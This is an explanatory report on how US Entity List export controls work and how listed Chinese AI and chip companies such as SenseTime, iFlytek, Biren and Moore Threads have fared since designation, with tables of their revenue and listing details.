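# How Chinese AI companies on the US Entity List have fared after designation

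## What an Entity List designation restricts

The Entity List is a US trade blacklist of foreign companies, institutes and individuals, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export rules, must first get a licence from BIS, which usually refuses. The list began in 1997 to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction and has since become a general security tool, according to *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, a 2019 explainer by William Carter and William Crumpler for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

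Between 2019 and 2025, BIS put much of China's AI industry on the list: the image-recognition software makers SenseTime and Megvii; the speech-recognition company iFlytek; the chip designers Biren, Moore Threads and Sophgo; the server maker Inspur and several of its subsidiaries; and the large language model developer Zhipu. DeepSeek, another model developer, was not on the list as of the latest reports, although many in Washington want it added.

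Designation legally restricts what suppliers may send to a company. It does not cover most of what the company does besides buying, so it is narrower than the word "blacklist" suggests.

### From committee vote to licence requirement

A listing begins with a vote of the End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the Departments of Commerce (the chair), State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets a standard well below proof in court. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

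The committee can add a company by majority vote, but it must vote unanimously to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company listed. BIS may remove a company that has given up the conduct that led to its listing and seems unlikely to resume it, but diplomacy can also lead to removal. In the same Federal Register (2025) notice that listed Zhipu, BIS removed three Indian nuclear-energy organisations, citing closer energy cooperation with India.

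After the vote, BIS publishes a rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it doesn't have to give advance notice or invite comments, and the rule can take effect immediately. The listings of Biren and Moore Threads took effect on 17 October 2023, the day BIS filed the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Goods already aboard a ship or plane that day could complete the journey if they arrived before 16 November.

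Once a company is listed, its suppliers are legally responsible for obtaining a licence. They need one to export items from the United States, re-export them from a third country, or transfer them within a country whenever the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. An entry can cover all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) or only some, and every entry discussed here covers all of them.

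Each entry also states how BIS will review licence applications. Under case-by-case review, BIS may grant or refuse a licence. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will normally refuse, though the applicant can try to rebut the presumption. A policy of denial is stricter. BIS retains considerable discretion under these policies, and CSIS cited Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, as an example. After listing Huawei, BIS issued and then extended a general licence for broad categories of transactions, and Huawei continued much of its business with US companies unimpeded.

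### Foreign-made chips and footnote 4

These restrictions apply only to items subject to the EAR, which include US-origin goods and foreign goods with more than a minimum share of controlled US content. A chip made in Taiwan might fall into neither category, but the foreign direct product rule can still make it subject to the EAR. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can be covered if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Most modern chip factories use some US machines, so the technical test is easy to meet.

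A second condition, about the buyer or the destination, limits the rule, and BIS has written several versions of it. One version applies to companies whose Entity List entry carries a footnote 4 designation. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains that BIS created this version in 2022, following the pattern of an earlier rule aimed at Huawei. Another version covers advanced AI chips and depends on where the buyer has its headquarters, regardless of whether BIS has listed the buyer. It is part of the country-wide chip controls, which have applied to every buyer in China since October 2022.

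A Chinese firm might, for example, design a chip and order it from a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips designed by others) that uses US tools.

If the firm is not on the Entity List, whether the foundry needs a US licence depends on the chip. The foundry can normally make a simple security-camera controller on an older production line and ship it without one. It needs a licence for an advanced AI chip because the customer has its headquarters in China. Chips between these extremes are harder to classify. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips, unless the designer has approved status or the foundry can rebut the presumption in another permitted way. BIS narrowed the permitted ways to rebut it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing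 by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

If BIS lists the firm without footnote 4, the foundry can usually keep making the camera chip, because the listing does not make a Taiwanese product subject to the EAR. The firm loses access to US-origin supplies, including the US software that engineers commonly use to design chips, unless BIS grants a licence. The AI chip still needs a licence, as it did before, but BIS now also reviews the application under the presumption of denial attached to the listing.

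With footnote 4, the camera chip needs a licence too, and BIS will normally refuse it. Ordering through an unlisted middleman does not avoid this requirement if the foundry knows where the chip is going. The rule also covers an item that will go into any part, component or equipment that the listed company produces, buys or orders. For a company that only designs chips and pays others to make them, footnote 4 therefore turns a listing from an inconvenience into the loss of its manufacturer.

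### What listing leaves alone

Section 744.11 regulates exports, re-exports and transfers of items. It does not cover a listed company's funding or what the company sells, so the company may still raise capital, float its shares and sell to customers in China. It may also download software released to the public, which the EAR broadly exempt, with exceptions for some encryption products. Open-source programming tools and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, therefore remain available.

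A listed company may generally buy items outside US jurisdiction, but a footnote 4 designation brings many foreign-made electronics under that jurisdiction. In principle, this includes even goods sold within China if they were made on a production line with the relevant US equipment, although US officials have much less power over a Chinese seller than over a Taiwanese one.

BIS had also held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity over a network is not an export. So until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving Chinese customers remote access to chips that required a licence to ship to them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

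These restrictions should hurt companies that sell software less than companies that build machines. CSIS predicted in 2019 that Megvii might suffer less than Hikvision, a camera maker that relied on specialised US components and had already begun stockpiling them.

News coverage often confuses the Entity List with other US measures. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it regards as tied to China's military, which mainly affects defence contracting, not exports. When Washington added more firms to that list in 2026, China retaliated by barring exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to ten US organisations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The Treasury handles investment bans. One of its programmes forbids Americans to trade the securities of certain named Chinese companies, and another, in force since January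 2025, restricts US investment in Chinese firms working on AI and advanced chips. Several of these measures can apply to the same company. If it loses an American investor, the Treasury's rules are a more likely legal cause than the Entity List.

### The listings

The following details come from the Federal Register notices. Each date is when the listing took effect, and the entity counts include organisations unrelated to the companies named.

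| Date | Companies | Entities added | Stated ground | Licence policy | Footnote 4 in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek | 28 | Role in repression and high-technology surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang | Presumption of denial; case-by-case for a few items | No |
| 2 March 2023 | Inspur Group (the parent) | 37 | Acquiring or trying to acquire US items for China's military modernisation | Presumption of denial | Yes |
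| 17 October 2023 | Biren, Moore Threads | 13 | Developing advanced computing chips | Presumption of denial | Yes |
| 16 January 2025 | Sophgo | 16 | Supporting advanced chip development; supplying Chinese public security bodies; risk of diversion to Huawei | Presumption of denial | Yes |
| 16 January 2025 | Zhipu | 11, of which 10 Zhipu companies | Advancing military modernisation through AI research | Presumption of denial | No |
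| 25 March 2025 | Six Inspur subsidiaries | 12 | Helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use | Policy of denial for the Inspur units | Yes |

The exceptions in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) are of little use to an AI company, since they cover items such as consumer and medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. The notice has no footnote 4 because that designation did not exist in 2019. BIS appears to have added it to SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in October 2022, so the original notice is a poor guide to their current restrictions. However, BIS listed Zhipu without footnote 4 on the same day that *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gave Sophgo the designation. BIS did not explain why, but one possible reason is that Zhipu develops models and does not order chips of its own design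 from foundries.

The stated grounds for designation have also changed. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected to what police in Xinjiang were doing with the companies' help. In *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), it accused Inspur Group of procuring US goods for the military. It listed Biren and Moore Threads because they were developing advanced chips, which can support AI for weapons and surveillance. That reasoning does not depend on who buys the chips, so it could apply to any successful Chinese designer of AI chips.

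### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

A listing applies only to the legal entities it names. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so a supplier could sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed parent, provided the supplier did not know that the goods would pass to the parent. BIS therefore named seven Biren companies and ten Zhipu companies individually.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named only Inspur's parent company in 2023. Chip companies and their advisers then tried to work out whether sales to the subsidiaries had to stop, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. Reuters could not establish whether the US chip makers Nvidia and AMD had continued to supply them. BIS settled the legal question in March 2025, when it named six subsidiaries in *Additions to the Entity List*.

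In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. BIS would no longer have had to list those subsidiaries by name. It suspended the rule about six weeks later, for a year from 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

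DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. On 9 November 2026, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US entities for the same two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributed that step to the eighth round of trade talks. BIS has not withdrawn the Affiliates Rule, which will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again. Until then, the Entity List does not cover subsidiaries that it does not name.

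### The problem of comparison

Comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones does not isolate the effect of listing, because country-wide chip controls restrict both. Since October 2022, as Morrison Foerster describe it, BIS has expanded its controls "in fits and starts" to limit the computing power available to any company headquartered in China. Even an unlisted AI developer in Beijing needs a licence for the best Nvidia chips, and an unlisted chip designer needs one before TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, can make an advanced AI processor for it.

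The rule of November 2026 further narrowed the gap between listed and unlisted Chinese companies. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to grade chips. At roughly 15,800 units each, about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold, which is a small cluster by the standards of a leading AI laboratory.

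Comparing a company before and after its listing works little better, because BIS tends to issue listings and general rules together. When it listed Biren and Moore Threads, it referred to an upcoming amendment to the advanced computing regulations. It announced the Sophgo listing and the tighter foundry rules together in a January 2025 statement. If a chip designer lost its foundry in the month of either announcement, we cannot tell from the date alone which measure was responsible. BIS also picks companies that build advanced chips or supply the state, and Beijing has its own reasons to support those companies.

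Listed companies still face some restrictions that unlisted ones do not. A footnote 4 designation cuts a company off from ordinary foreign-made chips that an unlisted competitor can still order. Any listing cuts off ordinary US-origin servers, components and design software. When the US government licenses a particular AI chip for sale to China, as it has done with some Nvidia products since 2025, an unlisted company may be able to buy it, while a listed one still faces a presumption of denial. A listed company's trouble getting any of these products is reasonable evidence of the listing's effect, but its trouble getting the most advanced chips, or its success without them, mostly is not.

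## SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek since their listing in 2019

In October 2019, BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Eight were technology companies, and most of the others were police bodies. The face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii were the best-known start-ups in the group. *3 of China’s Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.’s Latest Blacklist* (Elegant, 2019) put SenseTime's value at $7.5 billion and Megvii's at $4 billion. iFlytek's shares already traded in Shenzhen.

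Since being added to the Entity List in 2019, SenseTime has gone public in Hong Kong and rebuilt its business around generative AI. Megvii has tried and failed twice to go public. iFlytek has more than doubled its revenue and moved its model training to Huawei chips. All three received the same designation, so it alone cannot explain why their results differed.

### Predictions and early results

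Within weeks of the announcement, The China Project published *‘Apocalyptic’*, an article named after one Chinese AI executive's description of the listing's effects. Investors had become nervous, US companies were wary of working with Chinese AI firms that might be listed next, and senior researchers were leaving the start-ups or preparing to leave. The article predicted that the listed companies would struggle to raise money, go public and justify their valuations.

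Financial analysts were calmer. The investment bank Jefferies pointed out that the companies could keep running their algorithms on computers they already owned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's leading AI start-ups hit by U.S. blacklisting*. The research firm Bernstein expected a "modest" effect on the camera maker Hikvision, with revenue falling only about 10% even after its stock of key components ran out. That estimate is a poor guide to the start-ups, since Bernstein considered Hikvision among the best prepared of the eight companies.

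The companies disputed the accusations or played down the damage. Megvii said that Xinjiang had provided about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. SenseTime, which had recently sold its majority stake in a police surveillance company in Xinjiang, said it was "deeply disappointed". iFlytek had won a contract in 2016 to supply voice-collection equipment to police in the Xinjiang city of Kashgar. It said it had planned for being put on the Entity List and expected little effect. Its shares fell 2.7% that day.

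SenseTime had the most obvious supply problem. Hardware brought in about half its revenue, and its cameras and other devices contained US chips, particularly Nvidia's. The South China Morning Post's *China AI champions like SenseTime are scrambling to survive Trump’s blacklist* reported that its founders planned to sell more software, which customers could install on their own cameras and servers. SenseTime also had time to adjust because it had raised about $2.5 billion the year before.

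By May 2020, The Wire China (2020) judged that the listing had changed less at SenseTime than people might think. Feng and Xue (2020), in *China’s AI unicorns overcame US tech ban but face bigger challenge*, similarly concluded that supply to the start-ups as a group had suffered less than feared, and that their dependence on government surveillance contracts was a more pressing problem. Surveillance made up 53.8% of AI use in China in 2019, but the market had become saturated as more competitors entered. An investor in Megvii told Feng and Xue that the industry had recognised this problem before the listing, although the conflict with the United States was a "catalyst" for change.

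### How much of SenseTime the listing covers

SenseTime also told investors, when it applied to go public in August 2021, that only one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, was on the Entity List. Its lawyers at Hughes Hubbard & Reed based this view on the wording of the entry. BIS had originally listed "Sense Time", but in 2020 it added the Beijing company's full name and treated "SenseTime" as an alias, according to Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction*.

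On this reading, a US supplier could sell to another SenseTime company if the goods were not destined for the Beijing unit. When Axios asked about the argument, the Commerce Department neither endorsed nor rejected it, saying only that it continually reviewed whether to add more parties (*Scoop*, 2021). SenseTime said it nevertheless applied export-control procedures across the group.

The suspended Affiliates Rule might not close this gap, because it extends restrictions from a listed company to the companies it owns, and many other SenseTime businesses are sister companies of the Beijing unit. The narrow reading may be one reason the listing disrupted SenseTime less than people expected, but SenseTime has not disclosed enough about its purchases to test this.

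### The Hong Kong share sale

A separate Treasury measure interrupted SenseTime's flotation. On 10 December 2021, three days after SenseTime published its prospectus, the Treasury put a subsidiary called SenseTime Group Limited on its list of Chinese military-industrial companies, whose public securities Americans may not trade. SenseTime postponed the sale to give investors time to consider the news, according to its *Expected Publication of Supplemental Prospectus and Postponement of the Listing* (2021).

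The ban had little direct legal effect on SenseTime's share offering, because the subsidiary it named had no publicly traded securities. According to SenseTime's *Amendments to the Prospectus* (2021), the company's lawyers concluded that Americans could still buy shares in the parent, the company going public. SenseTime excluded US investors anyway, citing changing US rules.

SenseTime reopened its Hong Kong IPO on 20 December. Nine cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a sale begins, had promised about $512 million. Lung and Li (2021), in *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*, named two state-backed funds among them. The overseas cornerstone investors were no longer taking part, according to Yicai Global's *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors*.

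SenseTime priced its shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of its range, and raised $740 million at a valuation of $16.4 billion (Murdoch and Wu, 2021). Cornerstone investors supplied more than two thirds of that money. SenseTime later increased the total to $851 million through an option to sell extra shares. In August, people familiar with the plans had talked of raising at least $2 billion.

US measures probably account for some of that shortfall, but 2021 was also a bad year to list a Chinese technology company. Beijing's crackdown on the sector had wiped out billions of dollars in market value and pushed Hong Kong down to fourth place among the world's markets for new listings, according to the South China Morning Post (2021). China was introducing two major data laws that autumn, and SenseTime told investors it could not predict how new data rules would affect it, as Fortune (2021) reported.

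### SenseTime's revenue and losses

The figures below come from SenseTime's *Annual Report 2021*, *Annual Report 2025* and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells.

| Period | Revenue (RMB billion) | Gross margin | Net profit or loss (RMB billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 1.85 | 56% | −3.43 |
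| 2019 | 3.03 | 57% | −4.97 |
| 2020 | 3.45 | 71% | −12.16 |
| 2021 | 4.70 | 70% | −17.18 |
| 2022 | 3.81 | 67% | −6.09 |
| 2023 | 3.41 | 44% | −6.49 |
| 2024 | 3.77 | 43% | −4.31 |
| 2025 | 5.01 | 41% | −1.78 |
| First half of 2026 | 2.91 | 41% | +0.62 |

SenseTime's large losses in 2020 and 2021 overstate how badly the business was doing, because most of them were accounting charges on early investors' preferred shares, which grew as the company's valuation rose. Its adjusted loss, which excludes those charges and some other items, was RMB0.88 billion in 2020 and RMB1.42 billion in 2021.

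SenseTime's revenue rose by 55% in the two years after the listing, which suggests that the listing was not catastrophic. Its gross margin also jumped in 2020, which is consistent with the founders' plan to move from hardware to software. But in October 2019, people familiar with the company had expected sales of about $900 million that year, and actual sales were roughly $440 million. The listing took effect with less than three months of the year left, so it can explain only part of the shortfall.

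SenseTime's main slump came later, when its revenue fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023. BIS tightened the restrictions on the company in October 2022, nine months into the first bad year. Weak demand in China and customers who did not pay look like bigger causes, and US export controls do not stop Chinese customers from paying. In June 2026, customers owed SenseTime RMB7.0 billion before allowances for bad debts, and 46% of that came from sales it had booked more than three years earlier.

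SenseTime's first-half profit in 2026, its first since going public, depended on gains in the value of its investments. The adjusted result was a loss of RMB386 million, even after including RMB521 million in gains from disposing of subsidiaries. Still, the underlying business is improving. The adjusted loss had been RMB1.18 billion a year earlier, and revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose by 30% to RMB3.79 billion, according to SenseTime (2026). Lower staff costs have also helped. SenseTime had 2,668 employees in June 2026, compared with about 6,100 at the end of 2021, although some of the reduction came from spinning off businesses.

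### From face recognition to generative AI

In 2021, SenseTime earned RMB2.14 billion, or 46% of its revenue, from its Smart City business, which sold camera-analysis software to city governments. In 2025, all its computer-vision work brought in only RMB1.08 billion. The categories have changed, so the comparison is rough, but the business that led to SenseTime's listing has clearly shrunk. Generative AI, which includes renting out computing power and selling models and applications, grew to 72% of revenue in 2025 and 80% in the first half of 2026.

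This shift made SenseTime more dependent on advanced chips, although in 2019 it had planned to become less dependent on them. It also required a lot of capital, which SenseTime raised by repeatedly selling new shares to selected investors.

The first of these placings raised about HK$2 billion in June 2024, according to Slaughter and May (2024), the law firm that advised the banks. SenseTime expected a net HK$2.8 billion from the second, in December 2024, and Bamboo Works' *BRIEF* put the third, in July 2025, at HK$2.5 billion. Two more, in December 2025 and April 2026, raised a net HK$3.1 billion and HK$3.2 billion. The five raised about HK$13.7 billion in total, roughly twice the proceeds of the initial public offering.

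SenseTime sold the new shares at half the flotation price or less, which diluted existing shareholders. It also kept the December 2025 sale outside the United States, as SenseTime's *Placing of New Class B Shares Under General Mandate* (2025) specified. So the prediction that listed companies would struggle to raise money was wrong about the amount SenseTime could raise, though perhaps less wrong about the share price.

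### SenseTime's computing supply

SenseTime had 1,170 petaflops of computing power at the end of 2021 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). It reached 25,000 petaflops by August 2025, according to TMTPost's *SenseTime Reports Strong H1 2025 Results* (2025), and 48,000 a year later. The 2021 figure may use a different level of numerical precision, so it may not be comparable with the later ones, but computing power nearly doubled in the most recent year.

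Chinese chips supplied some of this growth. In August 2025, SenseTime was running a mixed cluster of 5,000 domestic chips. It said that training there was 95% as efficient as on a cluster of identical chips. That figure measures the efficiency lost by mixing chips and does not compare them with Nvidia's. SenseTime has since worked with more than a dozen chip suppliers, including Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon. It also earmarked 40% of the money from its April 2026 placing for infrastructure, with a focus on domestic chips. In the third quarter of 2026, it completed a cluster of 10,000 accelerators for inference, which means running trained models.

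SenseTime does not seem to have replaced foreign chips entirely. In its 2026 results, it distinguishes "domestic" computing from "advanced" computing and says the advanced kind sped up the training of models that handle long documents and tasks, but it doesn't name the manufacturers. Its 2025 annual report also includes a speed test on the A800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China under the country-wide controls. Neither detail shows when or how SenseTime got access to such chips.

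In 2019, SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, hoped the company might eventually design its own replacements for US chips. Sunrise, a company spun out of SenseTime's chip business, has reportedly raised RMB2 billion at a valuation of about RMB20 billion (TechNode, *SenseTime spinout Sunrise reportedly raises RMB2 billion at RMB20 billion valuation*, 2026). The listing gave SenseTime an early reason to develop its own chips, but country-wide controls later gave every Chinese AI company a similar reason.

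### Megvii's failed flotations

The designation came at the worst time for Megvii, which had applied to float in Hong Kong in August 2019 and expected to begin trading around the end of November. One of its bankers said the team was "taken aback", although Megvii initially kept to its plans. In November, Reuters reported that the exchange's listing committee had asked for more information, and Megvii let the application lapse in February 2020. The designation is the most likely reason for the delay that ended the flotation, although it did not prohibit Megvii from going public.

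The Entity List designation is a much weaker explanation for Megvii's later failure to list in Shanghai. Megvii applied in March 2021 to the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The exchange's listing committee approved the application that September, but the Chinese securities regulator still had to register the share sale. Megvii waited more than three years, then withdrew its application in late 2024 and remained private.

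American officials were not involved in that decision, and Chinese regulators did not bar companies on the Entity List from going public. CloudWalk, a face-recognition rival that BIS added to the list in May 2020, floated on the same Shanghai board in 2022. Megvii's finances may have made it harder for the company to go public. It lost about RMB3.3 billion in 2020 on revenue of about RMB1.4 billion, although, as at SenseTime, much of the loss came from preferred shares. It also depended on the same crowded surveillance market. The regulator never publicly explained the delay, so its reasons can only be inferred.

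### iFlytek and its Huawei-trained models

iFlytek could not lose a flotation, since it had been public since 2008, and it sold more to schools, hospitals and consumers than the face-recognition companies did. In a memo after the listing, chief executive Liu Qingfeng told employees that he still expected good results for the rest of 2019, as TechNode reported at the time. Revenue that year was RMB10.1 billion, according to iFlytek's annual reports, and it reached RMB18.3 billion in 2021 and RMB23.3 billion in 2024.

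iFlytek's profit rose from RMB0.82 billion in 2019 to RMB1.56 billion in 2021, then fell to RMB0.56 billion in 2022 and was no higher in 2024. If the 2019 listing had badly damaged the company, the damage should have appeared before 2022. The later fall coincided with pandemic lockdowns, tighter US controls and then heavy spending on large language models, and the company's accounts do not separate their effects.

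The listing more clearly limited iFlytek's choice of chips. After the US imposed country-wide chip controls on China in October 2022, unlisted Chinese developers could still buy the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, but iFlytek needed a licence even for those.

iFlytek turned to Huawei. In October 2023, the two companies launched Feixing-1, a computing platform that uses Huawei's Ascend chips, and iFlytek began training its Spark language models on it. This was more work than swapping one processor for another, because developers had written most AI training software for Nvidia's chips and engineers had to adapt it. In January 2025, iFlytek released Spark X1, a model designed for multi-step reasoning, which it said it had trained entirely on domestic computing. Many unlisted Chinese developers were still training on Nvidia chips at that point, so iFlytek's early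 switch is better evidence of a listing effect than its revenue or profit.

According to press reports since 2023, listed Chinese AI companies have rented access to restricted Nvidia chips in data centres owned by others.

### Lost partners and suppliers

The listing also affected relationships that export rules do not directly prohibit. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began reassessing its partnership with SenseTime within days of the announcement. Its review of its iFlytek partnership had started in June 2019, four months before the listing, and Rutgers University had already cut ties with the company. MIT ended the iFlytek partnership in early 2020. Concern about surveillance in Xinjiang therefore preceded the listing and contributed to both it and the universities' decisions, so not every lost partnership can be counted as an effect of the Entity List.

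Statistical evidence on suppliers suggests similar caution among businesses. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, used supply-chain records to identify US companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. It compared these suppliers with other US companies before and after the restrictions.

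The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. Their shares fell about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million per supplier on average and about $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined.

These estimates measure the cost to American sellers across many industries, with no separate result for AI companies, so they cannot show how much SenseTime, Megvii or iFlytek lost. They do suggest that a listing affects more trade than it legally restricts, because some suppliers stop selling to Chinese customers they could still lawfully serve.

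## The hardware makers listed from 2023 to 2025: Biren, Moore Threads, Sophgo and Inspur

The companies that BIS listed from 2023 onwards had fewer ways to adapt than SenseTime or iFlytek. SenseTime, for example, could sell more software for cameras its customers already had. Biren and Moore Threads design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, but they own no factories. If they lose the foundry that makes their chips, they have nothing to sell once their stock runs out.

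Switching foundries is slow because engineers fit each chip design to one foundry's production process. Moving a design means redoing much of that work, and the chip may be slower if the new process is less advanced. Under footnote 4, a new foundry that uses US technology would also need a BIS licence, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard told clients in 2023.

### How the designers lost TSMC

Biren lost its foundry before it was listed. In August 2022 it unveiled the BR100, a chip it said had three times the peak performance of equivalent products. The country-wide chip controls followed in October, and TSMC suspended work for Biren to comply with them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Korea Times' *US sanctions on Biren and Moore Threads strike strong blow*. TrendForce's *Huawei May Emerge as a Winner as the U.S. Tightens Export Restrictions* (2023) reported that analysts at the investment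 bank Nomura were not surprised when BIS listed Biren a year later. They said the 2022 controls had already been disrupting its operations, and they expected the listing to have a fairly limited effect on Chinese chip design.

The listing did stop Biren and Moore Threads from going back to TSMC with weaker chips, because footnote 4 applies to those chips too. The country-wide controls, by contrast, depend on how powerful a chip is, so an unlisted designer can weaken a chip until its foundry no longer needs a licence. MetaX and Enflame, two rivals of Biren, reportedly took weakened designs to TSMC in late 2023.

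The listing seems to have been the decisive event for Moore Threads. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025) reports that the company lost access to TSMC in October 2023 because of the designation. It had to look for new suppliers, which slowed its research and threatened to raise its costs. BIS tightened the country-wide controls that same month, so Moore Threads might have lost TSMC for its strongest AI chips anyway. But it also sold graphics cards to consumers, and the general controls would probably not have applied to many of those.

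In November 2024, on instructions from the Commerce Department, TSMC stopped making AI chips for Chinese customers generally at 7 nanometres and below (smaller figures indicate more advanced production). TechNode (2024) reported that Samsung's foundry business imposed similar limits. Unlisted designers then lost most of their advantage over listed ones, which had lasted about thirteen months for advanced AI chips.

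### Sophgo and the chip in Huawei's processor

The November 2024 cut-off followed the discovery that a chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor built from several chips, matched one that Sophgo had ordered from TSMC. Sophgo is a chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining equipment. Huawei could no longer order from TSMC, so the match suggested that someone had used Sophgo's order to supply Huawei. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail.

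TSMC, Sophgo's leading foundry, had reportedly already halted shipments to the company in October 2024, before BIS listed it in January 2025. The listing made it much harder for Sophgo to return to TSMC, and extended its supply problem to simpler chips and to every other foundry that uses US tools.

The affair may have hurt Sophgo's unlisted competitors more than Biren or Moore Threads, which had already lost access to TSMC. The foundry rules that accompanied the listing covered certain AI-capable chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, including chips from unlisted designers. Alan Estevez, a Commerce Department official, said the department was holding foundries "accountable for verifying" that their chips did not reach restricted companies.

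### Biren's lost years and recovery

Biren could not make the BR100 at TSMC, so it turned to a simpler chip, the BR106. According to Tom's Hardware's *Blacklisted Chinese AI GPU champ Biren preps for IPO at $2.19B valuation*, SMIC, China's leading foundry, most likely made the BR106, and Biren had stopped publishing performance figures. The article attributed the change to the Entity List, but the 2022 suspension is at least as likely a cause.

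The table draws on Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its disclosures to investors before its share sale, and its interim results for the first half of 2026. Like SenseTime's, Biren's adjusted loss excludes accounting charges on early investors' shares and some smaller items. The charges on shares made up RMB15.5 billion of Biren's RMB16.5 billion net loss in 2025.

| Period | Revenue (RMB million) | Gross margin | Research spending (RMB million) | Adjusted loss (RMB million) |
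|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 0.5 | – | 1,018 | 1,038 |
| 2023 | 62 | 76% | 886 | 1,051 |
| 2024 | 337 | 53% | 827 | 767 |
| 2025 | 1,035 | 54% | 1,476 | 874 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,236 | 43% | 804 | 337 |

Biren cut its research spending by 19% between 2022 and 2024, when it was trying to replace its most important product. The cut is the clearest sign of damage in its accounts, although they don't show how much of the damage came from the listing and how much from the earlier controls. In June 2025, state-linked investors led a funding round of about RMB1.5 billion, according to Reuters' *China AI chip firm Biren raises new funds, plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Biren's research spending rose by 78% that year.

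Biren went public in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026. It sold shares at HK$19.60 each, and investors applied for more than 2,000 times the number on offer, according to Fangda Partners (2026), one of its law firms. The sale brought in a net RMB5.6 billion. In July, Biren raised another HK$7.0 billion by selling 153 million new shares, which works out at about HK$46 a share. Unlike SenseTime, Biren sold its later shares for more than its IPO price.

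The designation did restrict who could buy shares in Biren's offering. The US Treasury's investment rules bar Americans from investing in Entity List companies that design advanced chips, but exempt passive purchases of publicly traded shares. Biren's lawyers concluded that Americans could not take part in the offering but could buy shares on the exchange afterwards. Being on the Entity List can therefore affect a chip designer's fundraising as well as its access to US exports.

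Before the sale, Biren told investors that its companies on the Entity List had stopped buying some essential items and services from their previous suppliers. It said it had since replaced all of them with Chinese suppliers or in-house work, and that no customer or investor had left because of the designation. It also said that it bought nothing subject to US export controls, but outsiders would need to know which foundry it uses, and what equipment the foundry uses, to check this. The replacements may not be as good as the originals.

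Still, Biren can now deliver in volume. In 2025 it mass-produced the BR106 and a second chip, the BR166, and supplied several clusters of more than a thousand chips each. It has since begun volume deliveries to large internet companies, which are demanding buyers. Its next series, the BR20X, was due to go on sale in 2026 and in the middle of that year was still moving "toward launch and production".

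### Moore Threads and its fast route to market

Zhang Jianzhong, a former head of Nvidia's China business, founded Moore Threads in 2020. Investors valued it at more than RMB20 billion before its designation and, on one estimate, at RMB25.5 billion in 2024, so the designation did not deter them. In September 2025 the Shanghai exchange's listing committee cleared its plan to raise RMB8 billion, less than three months after the company applied. Megvii's application to the same board had stalled for years. Moore Threads' shares rose by over 400% on their first day of trading, 5 December 2025, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*.

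Investors were buying into an unprofitable company. Moore Threads' revenue had grown from RMB46 million in 2022 to RMB432 million in 2024, but it lost RMB4.6 billion over those three years. It had also changed what it sold, with clusters of AI chips bringing in 42% of its 2024 revenue.

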